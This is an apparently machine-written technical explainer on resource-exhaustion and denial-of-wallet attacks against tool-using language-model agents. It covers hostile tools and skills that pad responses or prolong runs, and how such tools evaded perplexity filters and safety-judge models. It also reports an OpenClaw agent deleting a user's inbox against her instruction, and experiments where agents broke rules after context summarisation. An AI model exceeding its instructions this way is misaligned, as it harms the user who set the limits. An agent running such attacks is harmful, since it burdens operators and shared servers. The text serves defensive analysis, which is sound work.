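# Availability and resource exhaustion attacks against tool-using language model agents

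## How an agent depends on its tools, and what can be exhausted

A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop: it calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. The tools may be a web search, a database, a calendar or a program that runs code. The host is an ordinary program that builds each input to the model, carries out the tool calls and can stop the run. Good tools let an agent do a great deal, but a tool that responds late, returns an error or returns far more text than needed can stall the agent, increase its costs or make its answer worse, even if the tool doesn't persuade the model of anything.

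An availability attack deliberately makes an agent unusable, and a resource exhaustion attack deliberately makes it use up something it needs. The two overlap heavily in practice. Tools also fail when nobody is attacking them, and whoever runs an agent has to handle those failures too.

### One task through the loop

Suppose a developer asks an agent why a software project no longer builds. The host sends the model the question, standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model can only produce text, so it outputs a request to call the package lookup tool with a package name. The host makes that call and waits. The tool response is whatever comes back, whether data, an error message or nothing. The host adds the response to the earlier material and calls the model again. The model's next output may be a request for a second lookup, a request to read a file, or its answer.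 A simple question might take three or four model calls, and a long job might take hundreds.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words. The context is all the text the model receives in one call, including any earlier tool responses the host has kept. The model needs that history on each call to carry on where it left off. Usually the host supplies it, but some model providers store the conversation themselves. Either way, earlier tool responses can end up in later inputs that the provider charges for, according to *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks that inflate an agent's costs. The study also cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, where the average sequence grew from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 in late 2025.

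The provider charges whoever holds the account, by the token, with separate prices for input and output. If call number i has pᵢ input tokens and oᵢ output tokens, a run of N calls costs

C = Σ (pᵢ × input price + oᵢ × output price), summed over i = 1 to N.

A tool can increase all three quantities. A long response adds to the input of later calls, a response that requires a long write-up increases the output, and a response that leads to more steps raises N. The tool's operator pays for none of these tokens and may even charge for each use of the tool.

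Many hosts reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting hosts to tool servers that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Agentic AI Foundation). A call goes from the host through client software to the MCP server, and often on to other services that the server calls, so a fault may start several steps away from any system the host's owner knows about. The July 2026 version removed sessions and made each request independent (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The host therefore has to maintain the conversation across requests and decide what to keep.

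The standard recommends that clients check structured responses against a schema, a description of the fields that a response should have. Zhang and colleagues point out that this check does not limit resource use, since a response can match the schema and still lead to a great deal of further work. The model is also a weak safeguard, because it picks its next step by what looks useful for the task. The host tracks the total resources used, and the model does not have that information unless the host provides it.

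### What can run out

Money is the obvious resource, but an agent depends on at least five others. Each has its own symptoms.

| Resource | How a tool can use it up | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Bulky responses and extra steps add billed tokens; some tools charge per call | Often nothing until the bill arrives; with a spending limit, a run that stops unfinished |
| Context space | Long responses fill the maximum input that the model accepts | An error, or an answer that overlooks earlier material because the host cut it to make room |
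| Time | The tool hangs, answers slowly or causes many extra steps | A long wait, then a late answer or a timeout |
| Tool quotas | Extra calls eat into the number that the tool's operator allows | Refusals from the tool, including for other runs on the same account |
| The host's memory and processor | The host must receive and decode a response before the model sees any of it | A slow or crashed application, which can take other users' runs down with it |
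| The model server's memory | Long inputs and outputs occupy graphics memory while a call is in progress | Slow replies or refused requests, for everyone who shares the server |

It is hard to identify the cause from the symptoms. A user who waits two minutes for an answer can't tell whether a tool is slow, the model server is overloaded, or the agent is making its fortieth unnecessary lookup. The last three resources are often shared, so the person who notices the problem may have had nothing to do with the run that caused it.

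The host's memory and processor deserve more attention than they usually get, because an attack can exhaust them without involving the model. For example, a small document in the data format XML can expand enormously when a program decodes it, if it contains nested definitions. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, count this among the older attacks that could drive up the running time of cloud software. A host that decodes tool responses carelessly has the same weakness, and could crash before the model reads any of the response. Resource faults also seem to be common in agent software. Zhang and colleagues report that an earlier project, AgentDoS, found 36 vulnerabilities of this general kind in 16 of 20 open-source agents.

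### Denial of service and denial of wallet

A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable or too slow to use. A denial-of-wallet attack makes the victim pay for needless computation.

The second idea, denial of wallet, comes from serverless computing, in which a developer uploads small functions and a cloud platform runs them on demand. The developer pays for the time each function runs, which platforms billed in steps of 100 milliseconds when Kelly and colleagues wrote. Because the platform adds capacity to meet demand, a flood of requests that would overwhelm an ordinary server leaves the service running but increases the developer's bill. Kelly and colleagues defined denial of wallet as the intentional, mass and continual invocation of serverless functions, to the point of financial exhaustion. The term was already in use, alongside "denial of capital" and "financial exhaustion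 attack", but they knew of no earlier academic analysis. They also knew of no publicly recorded attack, and estimated the possible damage from cost calculations and simulations.

A denial-of-wallet attack can run up the target's bill slowly over weeks, whereas a denial-of-service attack has to overwhelm the target's capacity. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) adds that performance often stays normal throughout, so conventional monitoring has trouble detecting the attack.

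Kelly and colleagues observed that timeouts and caps on requests mostly turn a denial of wallet attack into denial of service, because the service ends along with the spending. The same tradeoff applies to agents. A budget, meaning a limit on the tokens, money, time or calls that a whole run may use, keeps costs from growing indefinitely, but wasted work can use it up and cut the task off. An operator who sets a budget is therefore partly choosing between these two failures, though a sensible budget at least makes the size of the loss known.

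An attacker targeting serverless functions sends requests to the victim, whereas an attacker targeting an agent only answers requests that the victim's own host sends. Limiting how many requests an outsider may send, the standard defence against floods, therefore does not stop an outsider whom the host keeps calling.

### Where the risk stands in OWASP's list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of software risks that many security teams use as checklists. Its list for language model applications covers resource exhaustion under *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which describes applications that allow "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (an inference is one use of the model to produce output). The entry covers denial of service, denial of wallet and inputs too long for the context. It also covers copying a model through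 mass querying, which is more a matter of theft than of availability. In all of its example scenarios, the attacker sends input to the application, and none involves a tool that returns too much output.

Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth in the August 2026 edition of OWASP's LLM Top 10 (OWASP, 2026), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary that quotes the document at length, reports that the entry now centers on cost asymmetry, in which an attacker spends almost nothing to trigger expensive computation. The entry also covers agents more directly, listing chains of tools connected through MCP among the things that multiply the cost. It recommends spending caps and circuit breakers (rules that stop further calls once failures or spending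 pass a threshold) because counting requests is no longer enough.

According to Invicti, practitioners' votes made up three quarters of the ranking and incident data the remaining quarter, drawn from 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The four-place rise is therefore mainly evidence that practitioners worry more about runaway consumption than they did a year earlier, and weak evidence about how often attacks happen.

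### How this differs from prompt injection

Prompt injection, in which text that reaches the model alters its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, ranked first on the list. A tool response can carry such text, for instance an instruction to send private files to a stranger. Prompt injection aims to change what the agent does, whereas in a resource exhaustion attack the agent can keep doing exactly what the user asked, but slowly, expensively or without finishing. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that the task need not change and that a response may be well-formed, plausible and free of forbidden content while it drives up the cost of the run.

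The distinction is harder to draw when the package lookup returns a believable result, a lot of padding, and an invitation to make another call. Zhang and colleagues use this combination as their baseline attack. The invitation looks like prompt injection under OWASP's definition, since the agent makes calls that nobody intended. It may not count as prompt injection under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because the agent is still trying to fix the build and may well succeed.

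The invitation doesn't settle the question by itself, because legitimate tools issue them constantly. A search tool, for example, may return 20 results out of 300 and explain how to fetch the rest. It is more useful to consider the padding and the invitation separately. Once the host has put the padding into the context, it costs money even if the model ignores it, so teaching the model to disregard every suspicious instruction would not reduce that cost. The invitation works only if the model acts on it. A defence against prompt injection might help there if it could tell a malicious invitation from an ordinary notice about the next page, which seems difficult when both call for the same action.

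The hard case therefore belongs to both categories, and an operator who has dealt with prompt injection has dealt with at most half of it. The categories differ in what the attacker wants, which a host cannot observe, though it can observe the size of the responses, the number of calls the run has made and its cost so far.

### Who controls the response

The most obvious attacker is the operator of a malicious tool, who offers something useful and then abuses the traffic. In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker controls only the content of the tool's responses. They have no passwords, no access to the victim's files or internal network, and no influence over the model or its provider. The agent must already be able to call the tool, so the attack begins after the stage at which most organisations vet tools.

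An attacker can also gain control of an honest operator's server. To the host, this looks the same as a server that was malicious from the start, except that the tool has a good record and any approval it earned earlier is now misleading.

An attacker who can only write to a data source is in a weaker position. A search tool returns pages that strangers wrote, and a tool that reads bug reports returns whatever people typed into them. The tool may shorten or filter this text, so the attacker has less control over the size of a response and none over its timing. Still, Zhang and colleagues cite work that traced increases in token use, delay and infrastructure load to documents and shared memory as well as to tools.

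Outages and resource exhaustion are often accidental. A database query lacks a filter and returns the whole table, a service goes down, or an agent repeats a failing step until somebody looks at the bill. From inside the host, an accident may look the same as an attack, which is a reason to limit size, time and spending regardless of intent. An attacker, unlike a broken tool, may adapt to these limits, which matters when judging how well they work.

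### From one call to many

Early attacks that raised the cost of running language models targeted a single call. Engorgio made models produce very long outputs, and OverThink lengthened the reasoning that some models produce before they answer. AutoDoS, the attack in *Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), drove models to their maximum output length. On a simulated server, response times rose about 20-fold for a Gemma model and about 250-fold for a Ministral model, and graphics memory use rose more than 16-fold. The maximum output length limits what a single call can consume. An agent's run has no such natural limit, because the number of calls is not fixed when the run starts, each response can lead to another call, and the responses that the host keeps are added to later inputs. A cap on output limits only oᵢ in the cost formula, so pᵢ and N can still grow.

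## Large tool responses that are paid for again at every step

A large tool response costs money more than once because it stays in the input to later model calls. If a response arrives after the second call, the provider charges for it in the third call and every later one until the host removes or shortens it.

### How the total grows

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the total input of a run. Suppose the first call has P tokens of input and each tool response adds T tokens. Call number n then has P + (n − 1)T tokens of input, and N calls together have

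total input = N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T.

The first part of the formula is the starting material, which the provider charges for on each of the N calls. The second part counts each tool response once for every later call. This part grows roughly with the square of N, so doubling the length of a run can make it cost about four times as much. The formula leaves out the model's own outputs, which usually stay in the context too, so real totals are somewhat higher.

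Suppose an agent starts with 3,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and question, and makes 10 model calls, so N(N − 1)/2 is 45. If each tool response is 1,000 tokens long, the model processes 30,000 + 45,000 = 75,000 input tokens in total. If each response is 20,000 tokens long, the total is 30,000 + 900,000 = 930,000. If the host cuts each of those responses to 2,000 tokens before adding it to the context, the total falls to 120,000.

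A single large response can cause much of this damage. Suppose the first tool call returns 20,000 tokens and all the others return the normal 1,000. The extra 19,000 tokens are included in the input of nine later model calls, which adds 171,000 tokens and more than triples the total, to 246,000. If the same response arrived just before the last model call, it would add only 19,000.

Responses of this size are realistic. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (2026) draws on 1,465 tool calls from a production system, where the average response had 14,319 tokens. When the client software kept large responses out of the conversation and gave the model a short digest instead, the average was 2,909 tokens, including the parts of the full responses that agents later read.

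Much of this text seems of little use after it arrives. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked which lines of each tool response the agent referred to later in its messages, commands or reasoning. By this measure, the agents used 27% of the tokens on average and did not use 36% of the responses at all. This probably overstates the waste, because an agent may need to read a line to rule it out, which the measure would miss.

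A non-malicious tool can produce an extreme case. Franke (2026), in *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents*, had an agent debug a failing checkout in a demonstration web shop and then do an unrelated programming task. Near the end of the first task, a browser tool returned 2,478,818 characters, and the host included the accumulated history in 44 further requests. The whole session cost about $4.38. In a second session, which cost $1.28 to $1.44, the agent could replace old tool responses with short notes and fetch the originals if needed. Franke ran each setup only once, and the two agents saw different data, so the large response doesn't account for the whole difference in cost. On another task with smaller responses, the same method saved nothing.

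### What prompt caching changes

When a model reads text, the provider's servers calculate intermediate results for each token. With prompt caching, the provider stores these results. If a later input begins with exactly the same text, the servers reuse them and the provider charges a lower rate for that part. Caching suits an agent's history because each input normally repeats the previous one and adds new text at the end.

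OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to cache text on its recent models and at most 0.1 times the normal price to reuse it. It calculates that sending the same text in ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as sending it once, compared with 10 times without caching. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation lists the same default storage rate, with reuse at 0.1 times the input price on most models, 0.05 on Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.025 on Claude Fable 5.2.

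One token of tool output therefore costs (1.25 + 0.1 × R) times the normal input price, where R is the number of later calls that reuse it (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026, *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*). The table applies this formula to the ten-call example. The last column converts the charge into the equivalent number of tokens at the normal input price, assuming the cache works every time.

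| Tool responses | Total input tokens | Charged as, with caching |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens each | 75,000 | 21,300 |
| 2,000 tokens each | 120,000 | 36,150 |
| 20,000 tokens each | 930,000 | 303,450 |
| First one 20,000, the rest 1,000 | 246,000 | 60,250 |

Caching takes about two thirds off the cost of the run with 20,000-token responses. That run still costs 14 times as much as the one with 1,000-token responses, so keeping responses short is still necessary. On Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million input tokens, the input for the run with 20,000-token responses would cost $3.72 without caching and about $1.06 with it.

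The cost of rereading stored context also still grows quadratically, though at a tenth of the price or less. In a run of ten calls, storing new text costs more than rereading, but by a hundred calls rereading is the larger cost. Park and colleagues saw this in records of real sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The sessions averaged more than 80 steps, and rereading made up as much as 73% of the cost of the longest ones. Once the context holds 100,000 tokens, even a trivial file search can cost as much as 10,000 tokens of new input, because the model has to reread the whole context to process the result.

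The discount also depends on conditions that a run may not meet:

- The beginning of the input must match exactly. If the host edits or removes an early response, everything after the edit is new text as far as the cache is concerned.
- Stored text expires. Anthropic's default lifetime is five minutes, counted from the start of the last request that used the text. If a run waits longer than that for a slow tool, the next call pays the storage price for the whole context. Anthropic also offers a one-hour lifetime, with storage at twice the input price.
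- Providers differ. In 20 sessions at each of two providers, Zhang and colleagues found that caching reduced the cost by 50.2% at Mistral and by 0.9% at Groq, where the cache supplied only 2% of the input.

Some models cost more per token when the input is long. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once an input passes 100,000 tokens, and Park and colleagues report that input rates for the GPT-6 models they tested double above 272,000 tokens. One large tool response can therefore make every later call longer and more expensive per token.

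Cached tokens still count towards the maximum input, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, and towards the tokens-per-minute limit, according to OpenAI. An agent that reads nearly all of its input from the cache can therefore still run out of context or exhaust a shared quota.

### What the attacks cost

Zhang and colleagues tested how a malicious tool can exploit this mechanism. Their simplest attack combined padding with an invitation to make another call, and they also tested five variants of it. The main experiment had 243 runs across six model families, including benign runs for comparison. They calculated an amplification factor by dividing the total input of a run by the input of its first call. The highest was 14,293×, in a run with Mistral-Large.

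The dollar amounts were small. Among runs on models with a list price, the most expensive of 69 attacked runs cost $3.40 and the most expensive of nine benign runs cost $0.025. The medians were about $0.72 and $0.014, respectively, and 51 of the attacked runs cost more than $0.10. These figures exclude any caching discount, so an operator's actual bill could have been lower.

The ratio can be this large while the cost is this small because the first input was tiny. Each run opened with a message of two to ten tokens. If the first input had 100 tokens, including everything the host added, a factor of 14,293 would mean about 1.43 million input tokens. At OpenAI's 2024 list price for GPT-4o of $2.50 per million, that would cost roughly $3.57.

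Real agents start with much more text. Park and colleagues count about 12,800 tokens in Claude Code's standing instructions and tool descriptions alone. If the same 1.43 million tokens followed a first input of that size, the factor would be about 112, but the bill would be the same. The ratio depends so heavily on the length of the first input that it is a poor guide to how much an operator could lose.

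The factor also doesn't show how a run compares with normal use. In the ten-call example, a harmless run with 1,000-token responses has a factor of 25 simply because it makes ten calls. Benign runs in the experiment had similar factors, and one with GPT-4o reached 209. The table compares the median benign run with the median run under the simplest attack.

| Model | Benign run, median factor | Simplest attack, median factor |
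|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 5,778 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2 | 107 |
| Mistral-Large | 23.7 | 4,337 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| Nemotron-120B | 55.1 | 3,600 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.0 | 834 |

On GPT-4o and Mistral-Large, the attack multiplied the typical total by more than 160. On Llama 3.3, it had no effect in the typical run because every run ended within two turns. Across models and attacks, the size of the increase closely tracked the number of turns.

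A separate test held the length of each run constant at four turns and four tool calls, and every run succeeded. The simplest attack then cost only 25% more than a benign run at Groq and 31% more at Mistral, with caching included. The large costs in the main experiment therefore seem to require both large tool responses and an agent that continues for many more turns than the task needs.

The experiment used older models, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 dating from 2024 and Qwen3-235B from the spring of 2025. Newer models might be better at recognising a pointless request for another call, but the experiment doesn't show whether they are. Retained text still adds to the input cost of each later call, and newer models can hold more of it. Many current Claude models accept a million tokens. At that size, the input for one call to Opus 5.5 costs $4 without caching and $0.20 if all of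 it comes from the cache.

### Keeping, deleting or compressing old responses

Because old responses are expensive to keep, the host could discard them. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling them: keeping every response in full, deleting the earlier ones and leaving a marker in place of each, or replacing the earlier ones with a short summary of facts, which ordinary code produced without another model call. In 12 tasks, each new response repeated the facts so far, so the agent could do without the old ones. In another 12, each response contained a record that the agent needed later.

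On the tasks with repeated facts, keeping everything cost 35.9% more than deleting and 30.0% more than compressing at Mistral. At Groq, it cost 22.3% and 21.2% more. On the tasks that needed the history, compression succeeded on 10 of 12 at one provider and 11 of 12 at the other, while deletion succeeded on 2 of 12 at each.

The typical difference was only about a hundredth of a cent per run, so the success rates matter more than the percentages. Deletion saves a little money but makes most tasks that depend on earlier results fail. Compression did well, but the tasks probably favoured it because they had definite facts for the host's code to pick out. In a long error log or web page, nothing marks which details will matter ten steps later.

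Weinberger and Hozez, who work at a company that sells cost optimisation, found that compressing tool output can increase costs. In their main comparison of 2,908 Claude Code runs on 103 tasks, the most aggressive setting removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool output but increased the cost by 6.8%. Agents sometimes had to search again or run extra tests to recover what the compression had removed, and each extra turn meant paying for the whole context again. The possible saving was small because tool output accounted for only about 3% of the cost, while the standing instructions and tool descriptions accounted for about 75%.

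This conflicts less with Park and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because Weinberger and Hozez's runs averaged about 4.5 turns, too few for tool responses to pile up. Over 80 turns, the same kind of response costs far more, so shortening it saves more. An operator can tell which case applies from how long runs last and how much of the input comes from tools.

The timing of the cut also matters because of the cache. Suppose a context has 100,000 tokens, all cached, and the host removes a 20,000-token response from near the beginning. The other 80,000 tokens come after the edit, so the next call is charged 1.25 times the input price for them, equivalent to 100,000 tokens at the normal price, instead of 10,000 without the edit. Each later call saves the equivalent of 2,000 tokens, so it takes about 45 more calls to recover the extra cost. Shortening the response before it first enters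 the context avoids this cost, but the host then has less information about which parts the agent will need.

Many hosts compress the context once it reaches a set size. This keeps any single input from growing too large, but as *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) points out, it does not limit the total input over a run, because the context can fill up and shrink again any number of times. Limiting the total requires a separate rule for the whole run, such as the four limits that Zhang and colleagues go on to propose for the host.

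### A full context and lost instructions

If the input alone exceeds the model's maximum, Anthropic's service returns a "prompt is too long" error instead of an answer. If the input fits but leaves too little room for the answer, current models stop partway through it. Most current Claude models accept a million tokens, and some older ones accept 200,000. In Franke's debugging session, the input had reached 847,674 tokens by the end of the first task, so a 200,000-token model could not have continued without dropping most of the history.

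Hosts avoid the error by summarising older material when the context is nearly full, a step developers call compaction. A large tool response can trigger compaction sooner and at a bad time, and the summary may omit something the user cared about.

This apparently happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta. She had asked an agent built on OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire real inbox, and that she had to run to her computer to stop it. Yue's own diagnosis, in a post reproduced by the developer Simon Willison, was that the real inbox was so large that it "triggered compaction", during which the agent lost her original instruction.

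Experiments make the explanation plausible. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule such as "never email anyone outside the company", filled the context with other work, and then asked for something that broke the rule. None of the seven models broke it with the full history in view, but they broke it in 30% of runs after the host had summarised the history. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In the runs where Chen checked whether the summary kept the rule, agents never broke it when it was kept and broke it 38% of the time when it was missing.

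Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which made the problem worse. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that still contained the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Ordinary company rules were affected far more than rules against obvious harm, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, which the models tended to follow without being told.

The rule's placement made the greatest difference. Summarising raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule came as a user's instruction, but caused none when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that the host sends unchanged with every call. Putting the rule back after each summary, which took about 47 tokens, also reduced violations to zero. Either method adds little overhead for the host, and Yue's instruction might have survived if it had been kept in one of these ways.

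### Worse answers from long inputs

Even when everything fits in the context window, a model may use a long input less well than a short one. *LongFuncEval* (2025) had models answer questions about tool responses of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. Between the shortest and longest responses, GPT-4o's score fell by 7% and Mistral-Large's by 91%. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) reports the same figures and explains that the experimenters lengthened the responses by merging more records into one structured file. Questions that required combining several records were harder than those that required finding one, and models did better when the relevant part was near the end. The models are from 2024, so the size of the effect may have changed.

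*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models from 2025 and 2026 on long web searches. As the context grew, the models increasingly gave up, or gave a wrong answer while expressing doubt, long before the context window was full. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult search questions, 58% of runs with the model GLM-4.7 ended in one of these ways. Telling the model to keep searching made almost no difference.

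Summarising the history raised GLM-4.7's accuracy on the same questions from 33.8% to 49.0%, but it also raised the average number of tool calls from 28 to 63. The shorter context led the model to search for longer, so an operator who summarises to improve answers may not save any money.

Context length may not cause the decline, though. Xia and colleagues found that models also gave up more often when more of their earlier attempts had failed, even in contexts of similar length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separated length from the number of steps by testing agents with normal, padded and compressed contexts. Padding lowered success somewhat but did not make it fall any faster as tasks grew longer, while compression did. The paper concludes that the decline comes from carrying out many dependent steps, and that simply cutting the context is likely to backfire.

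The two results on summarising may differ because the tasks differ. Much of the history in a web search is dead ends, and the model may do better without it. In a chain of dependent decisions, a later step may need a detail that the summary left out. Since summarising a long history can help or harm depending on the task, there is a stronger case for keeping unnecessary material out of the context from the start.

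## Tools that prolong a run and still return the right answer

A run can be very expensive even if the host keeps every tool response short, because the model can produce the extra text. A tool that already has the correct answer can request another call many times before returning it, so the user gets the answer later and at a much higher price.

### How a tool holds back its result

In the example of the developer whose project no longer builds, a hostile package lookup tool could respond to several calls in a row that the search needs one more step. Each response may be only a sentence long, but the model has to write the text of every new call, and the tool can require that text to be long. Eventually the tool returns the correct version number and the agent repairs the build, so the developer has no reason to complain.

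Models make the extra calls because legitimate tools also require them. A booking system collects a traveller's details over several calls, and a model that uses a tool to start a slow job has to check back until the job finishes.

An operator who tracks only whether tasks succeed would see nothing wrong. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the excess cost as a harm whether or not the agent completes the task.

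### Why a limit on each output does not limit the run

Let M be the maximum number of output tokens for one model call. A run of n calls can reach this limit every time, so the only guarantee is

total output ≤ n · M.

With M = 8,000, one call can produce at most 8,000 tokens, 10 calls 80,000, and 50 calls 400,000. The input also grows if the host keeps earlier outputs in the context. Over ten calls that each produce 8,000 tokens, the model rereads a total of 360,000 tokens of its own text.

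Only a limit on a run's total output tokens addresses the problem directly. Lowering M does little to help. If the operator halves it to 4,000, the same 80,000 tokens take 20 calls instead of 10, and the run may cost more because each additional call rereads the context. The lower limit also cuts off legitimate tasks that need one long output, such as writing a report. Limiting n alone is similarly weak, since 50 permitted calls at 8,000 tokens each could still produce 400,000 tokens for a task that needed 300.

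### A 658-fold increase in a simulated agent

Zhang and colleagues cite *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) for an attack that increased a model's output by up to 658 times. The attack turned ordinary MCP tool servers into hostile ones that prolonged the run before returning their usual result. The experimenters tested six models on tasks from two standard collections, ToolBench and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The table shows the BFCL results, and its last column gives the change in speed, in tokens per second, of a harmless task running on the same model server.

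| Model | Normal output per query (tokens) | Output under attack (tokens) | Multiple | Task success, normal → attacked | Speed of other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658× | 83.8% → 78.2% | −39% |
| Llama-DeepSeek 70B | 157 | 68,464 | 436× | 95.4% → 76.3% | −45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 195 | 77,052 | 395× | 100.0% → 93.9% | −53% |
| GLM | 389 | 67,656 | 174× | 88.8% → 83.3% | −35% |
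| Seed 32B | 950 | 90,298 | 95× | 98.0% → 92.4% | −62% |
| Qwen3 32B | 770 | 67,585 | 88× | 98.5% → 82.7% | −66% |

The model with the largest multiple produced the fewest tokens under attack. Attacked outputs all fell between about 57,000 and 90,000 tokens, while normal outputs differed by a factor of 11. Like the amplification factor for input, the multiple mostly reflects a small baseline, so the third column is a better guide to the likely loss. At $15 per million output tokens, the list price of Claude Sonnet 4.6, 57,255 tokens cost about $0.86 and 87 tokens cost about a tenth of a cent.

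The agents still usually got the right answer, but their average success rate across both collections fell from about 93% to 84%.

For comparison, the experimenters also ran the single-call attack OverThink, which never produced more than about 13,000 tokens per query, as one would expect when M applies. A simpler hostile tool, written by hand without automated tuning, produced between about 33,000 and 71,000 tokens per query, though success rates were often much lower. Since a fairly crude tool can do much of the damage, the attack is more worrying than the sophistication of the full version might suggest.

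Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560. Peak use of the model server's working memory rose from under 1% to between 35% and 74%.

All of these experiments ran in an emulator with prepared tool responses, on tasks that needed only one tool and one user request. A real host adds lengthy standing instructions, other tools to choose from and possibly a timeout, any of which could change the results.

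### Why filters and safety judges missed it

The same experiments tested three kinds of defence. A statistical filter that flags text a language model finds unusually hard to predict did not separate the hostile tools' text from that of ordinary tools. The second defence asked the model to judge whether its own behaviour was suspicious, and the third had two separate safety models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, review the whole run. The model and the two safety models each flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs. These checks examine the content of a run rather than the resources it uses, which is where the harm lies.

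The third defence was a cap on the tokens or tool calls in each session. Unlike the other defences, it limited how much an attack could consume, but the attack still succeeded against most models within the cap and used up much of the allowance. The operator also can't tell from a cap which runs were under attack, because a long legitimate task can reach it too.

Monitoring could still help. Nobody in these tests compared a run's token use with the normal amount for the same task, and a jump from 87 output tokens to 57,255 would be hard to miss. That comparison requires a record of token use in normal runs, which a new deployment doesn't have.

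### Slower work for other users

On average, the attack roughly halved the speed of harmless work on the same server, with losses between 35% and 66% across the models and collections. This matters most to organisations that run their own model server for several teams, because a hostile tool used by one team can slow down all of them.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*. They ran Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor and made half to three quarters of the requests hostile, using a strong attack that produces very long outputs. Other users waited 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token of their answer, and each further token took about 7% longer.

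The delay was small because modern model servers use continuous batching, which admits a waiting request as soon as any running one finishes. A very long request occupies one place, and short requests keep passing through the others. Older servers processed requests in fixed groups, so a short request had to wait for the longest one in its group.

This protection depends on free memory. The server stores intermediate results for every token of every request in progress and rereads them each time it produces a new token. As the stored results grow, every user's tokens take slightly longer. When the memory is full, new requests wait, and the server may interrupt requests already in progress and redo part of the work later. Wang and colleagues measured waits for the first token as much as 75 to 742 times longer than normal, depending on the setup, once an attack had pushed a server into this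 state.

In the simulated-agent experiments, OverThink had little effect on other users' speed in most cases, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding for single long outputs. The slowdown came with the multi-call runs, which held far more text in memory. At the top of the measured range, 74% of the memory was in use, so a second run of the same size would not fit. An operator with a private model server should therefore monitor the use of this memory more closely than the length of any single answer.

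### The same idea in a full OpenClaw installation

*Clawdrain* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack on a complete installation of OpenClaw, the personal-agent program from the incident with Summer Yue's inbox. The attacker supplied a skill, an add-on that gives the agent instructions and code for a new kind of task. The skill made the agent go through a needless multi-step verification procedure before it delivered the genuine result. Dong and colleagues ran the attack at three levels of intensity with three commercial models and compared each run with a normal request.

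| Model | Normal input (tokens) | Input under attack (tokens) | Multiple | Cost at list price, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363 to 218,697 | 4.3× to 16.4× | $0.02 → $0.08 to $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 147,991 to 154,844 | 2.7× to 2.9× | $0.008 → $0.021 to $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 229,354 to 310,394 | 3.8× to 5.1× | $0.19 → $0.74 to $1.01 |

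These figures come from the November 2026 version of the paper. Zhang and colleagues cite 6× to 7× from an earlier version, so both sets of figures appear in the literature.

Eight of the nine attacked measurements ended with the expected result. The exception, Claude at the highest intensity, was also the most expensive. Its context filled up, the host summarised it, and the agent carried on but never returned the right answer. The operator would have paid about $1.01 at list prices, more than five times the normal amount.

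The dollar figures are upper limits, because Dong and colleagues priced all input at the full rate. In the failed Claude run, about 95% of the input came from the cache. If all of those tokens had been billed at a tenth of the full rate, the run would have cost roughly $0.22. Caching would also have made the normal run cheaper, so the ratio between the two costs would have changed much less than the cost of the failed run.

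### Why the multiples are so much smaller

Much of the drop from 658× to 16× comes from a larger baseline, so it is weak evidence that the attack mostly fails outside the laboratory. In the simulation, the normal run in the 658× case had 87 output tokens. A normal OpenClaw request with Claude already takes more than 60,000 input tokens, mainly because an agent of this kind rereads its instructions and history at every step. Adding the simulation's 57,000 extra output tokens to that request would raise its cost from $0.19 to about $1.04, a multiple of 5.6. The attacks that Dong and colleagues actually ran on Claude multiplied the cost by 4.0 to 5.4.

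OpenClaw agents can run code, and when the skill demanded a long text, some wrote a short script to produce it. DeepSeek did so early on, and its input hardly changed as the intensity rose. Gemini wrote some of the text itself before it switched to a script. Claude went through a lot of trial and error. No run produced more than 5,333 output tokens, which is less than a tenth of the smallest output under attack in the simulation.

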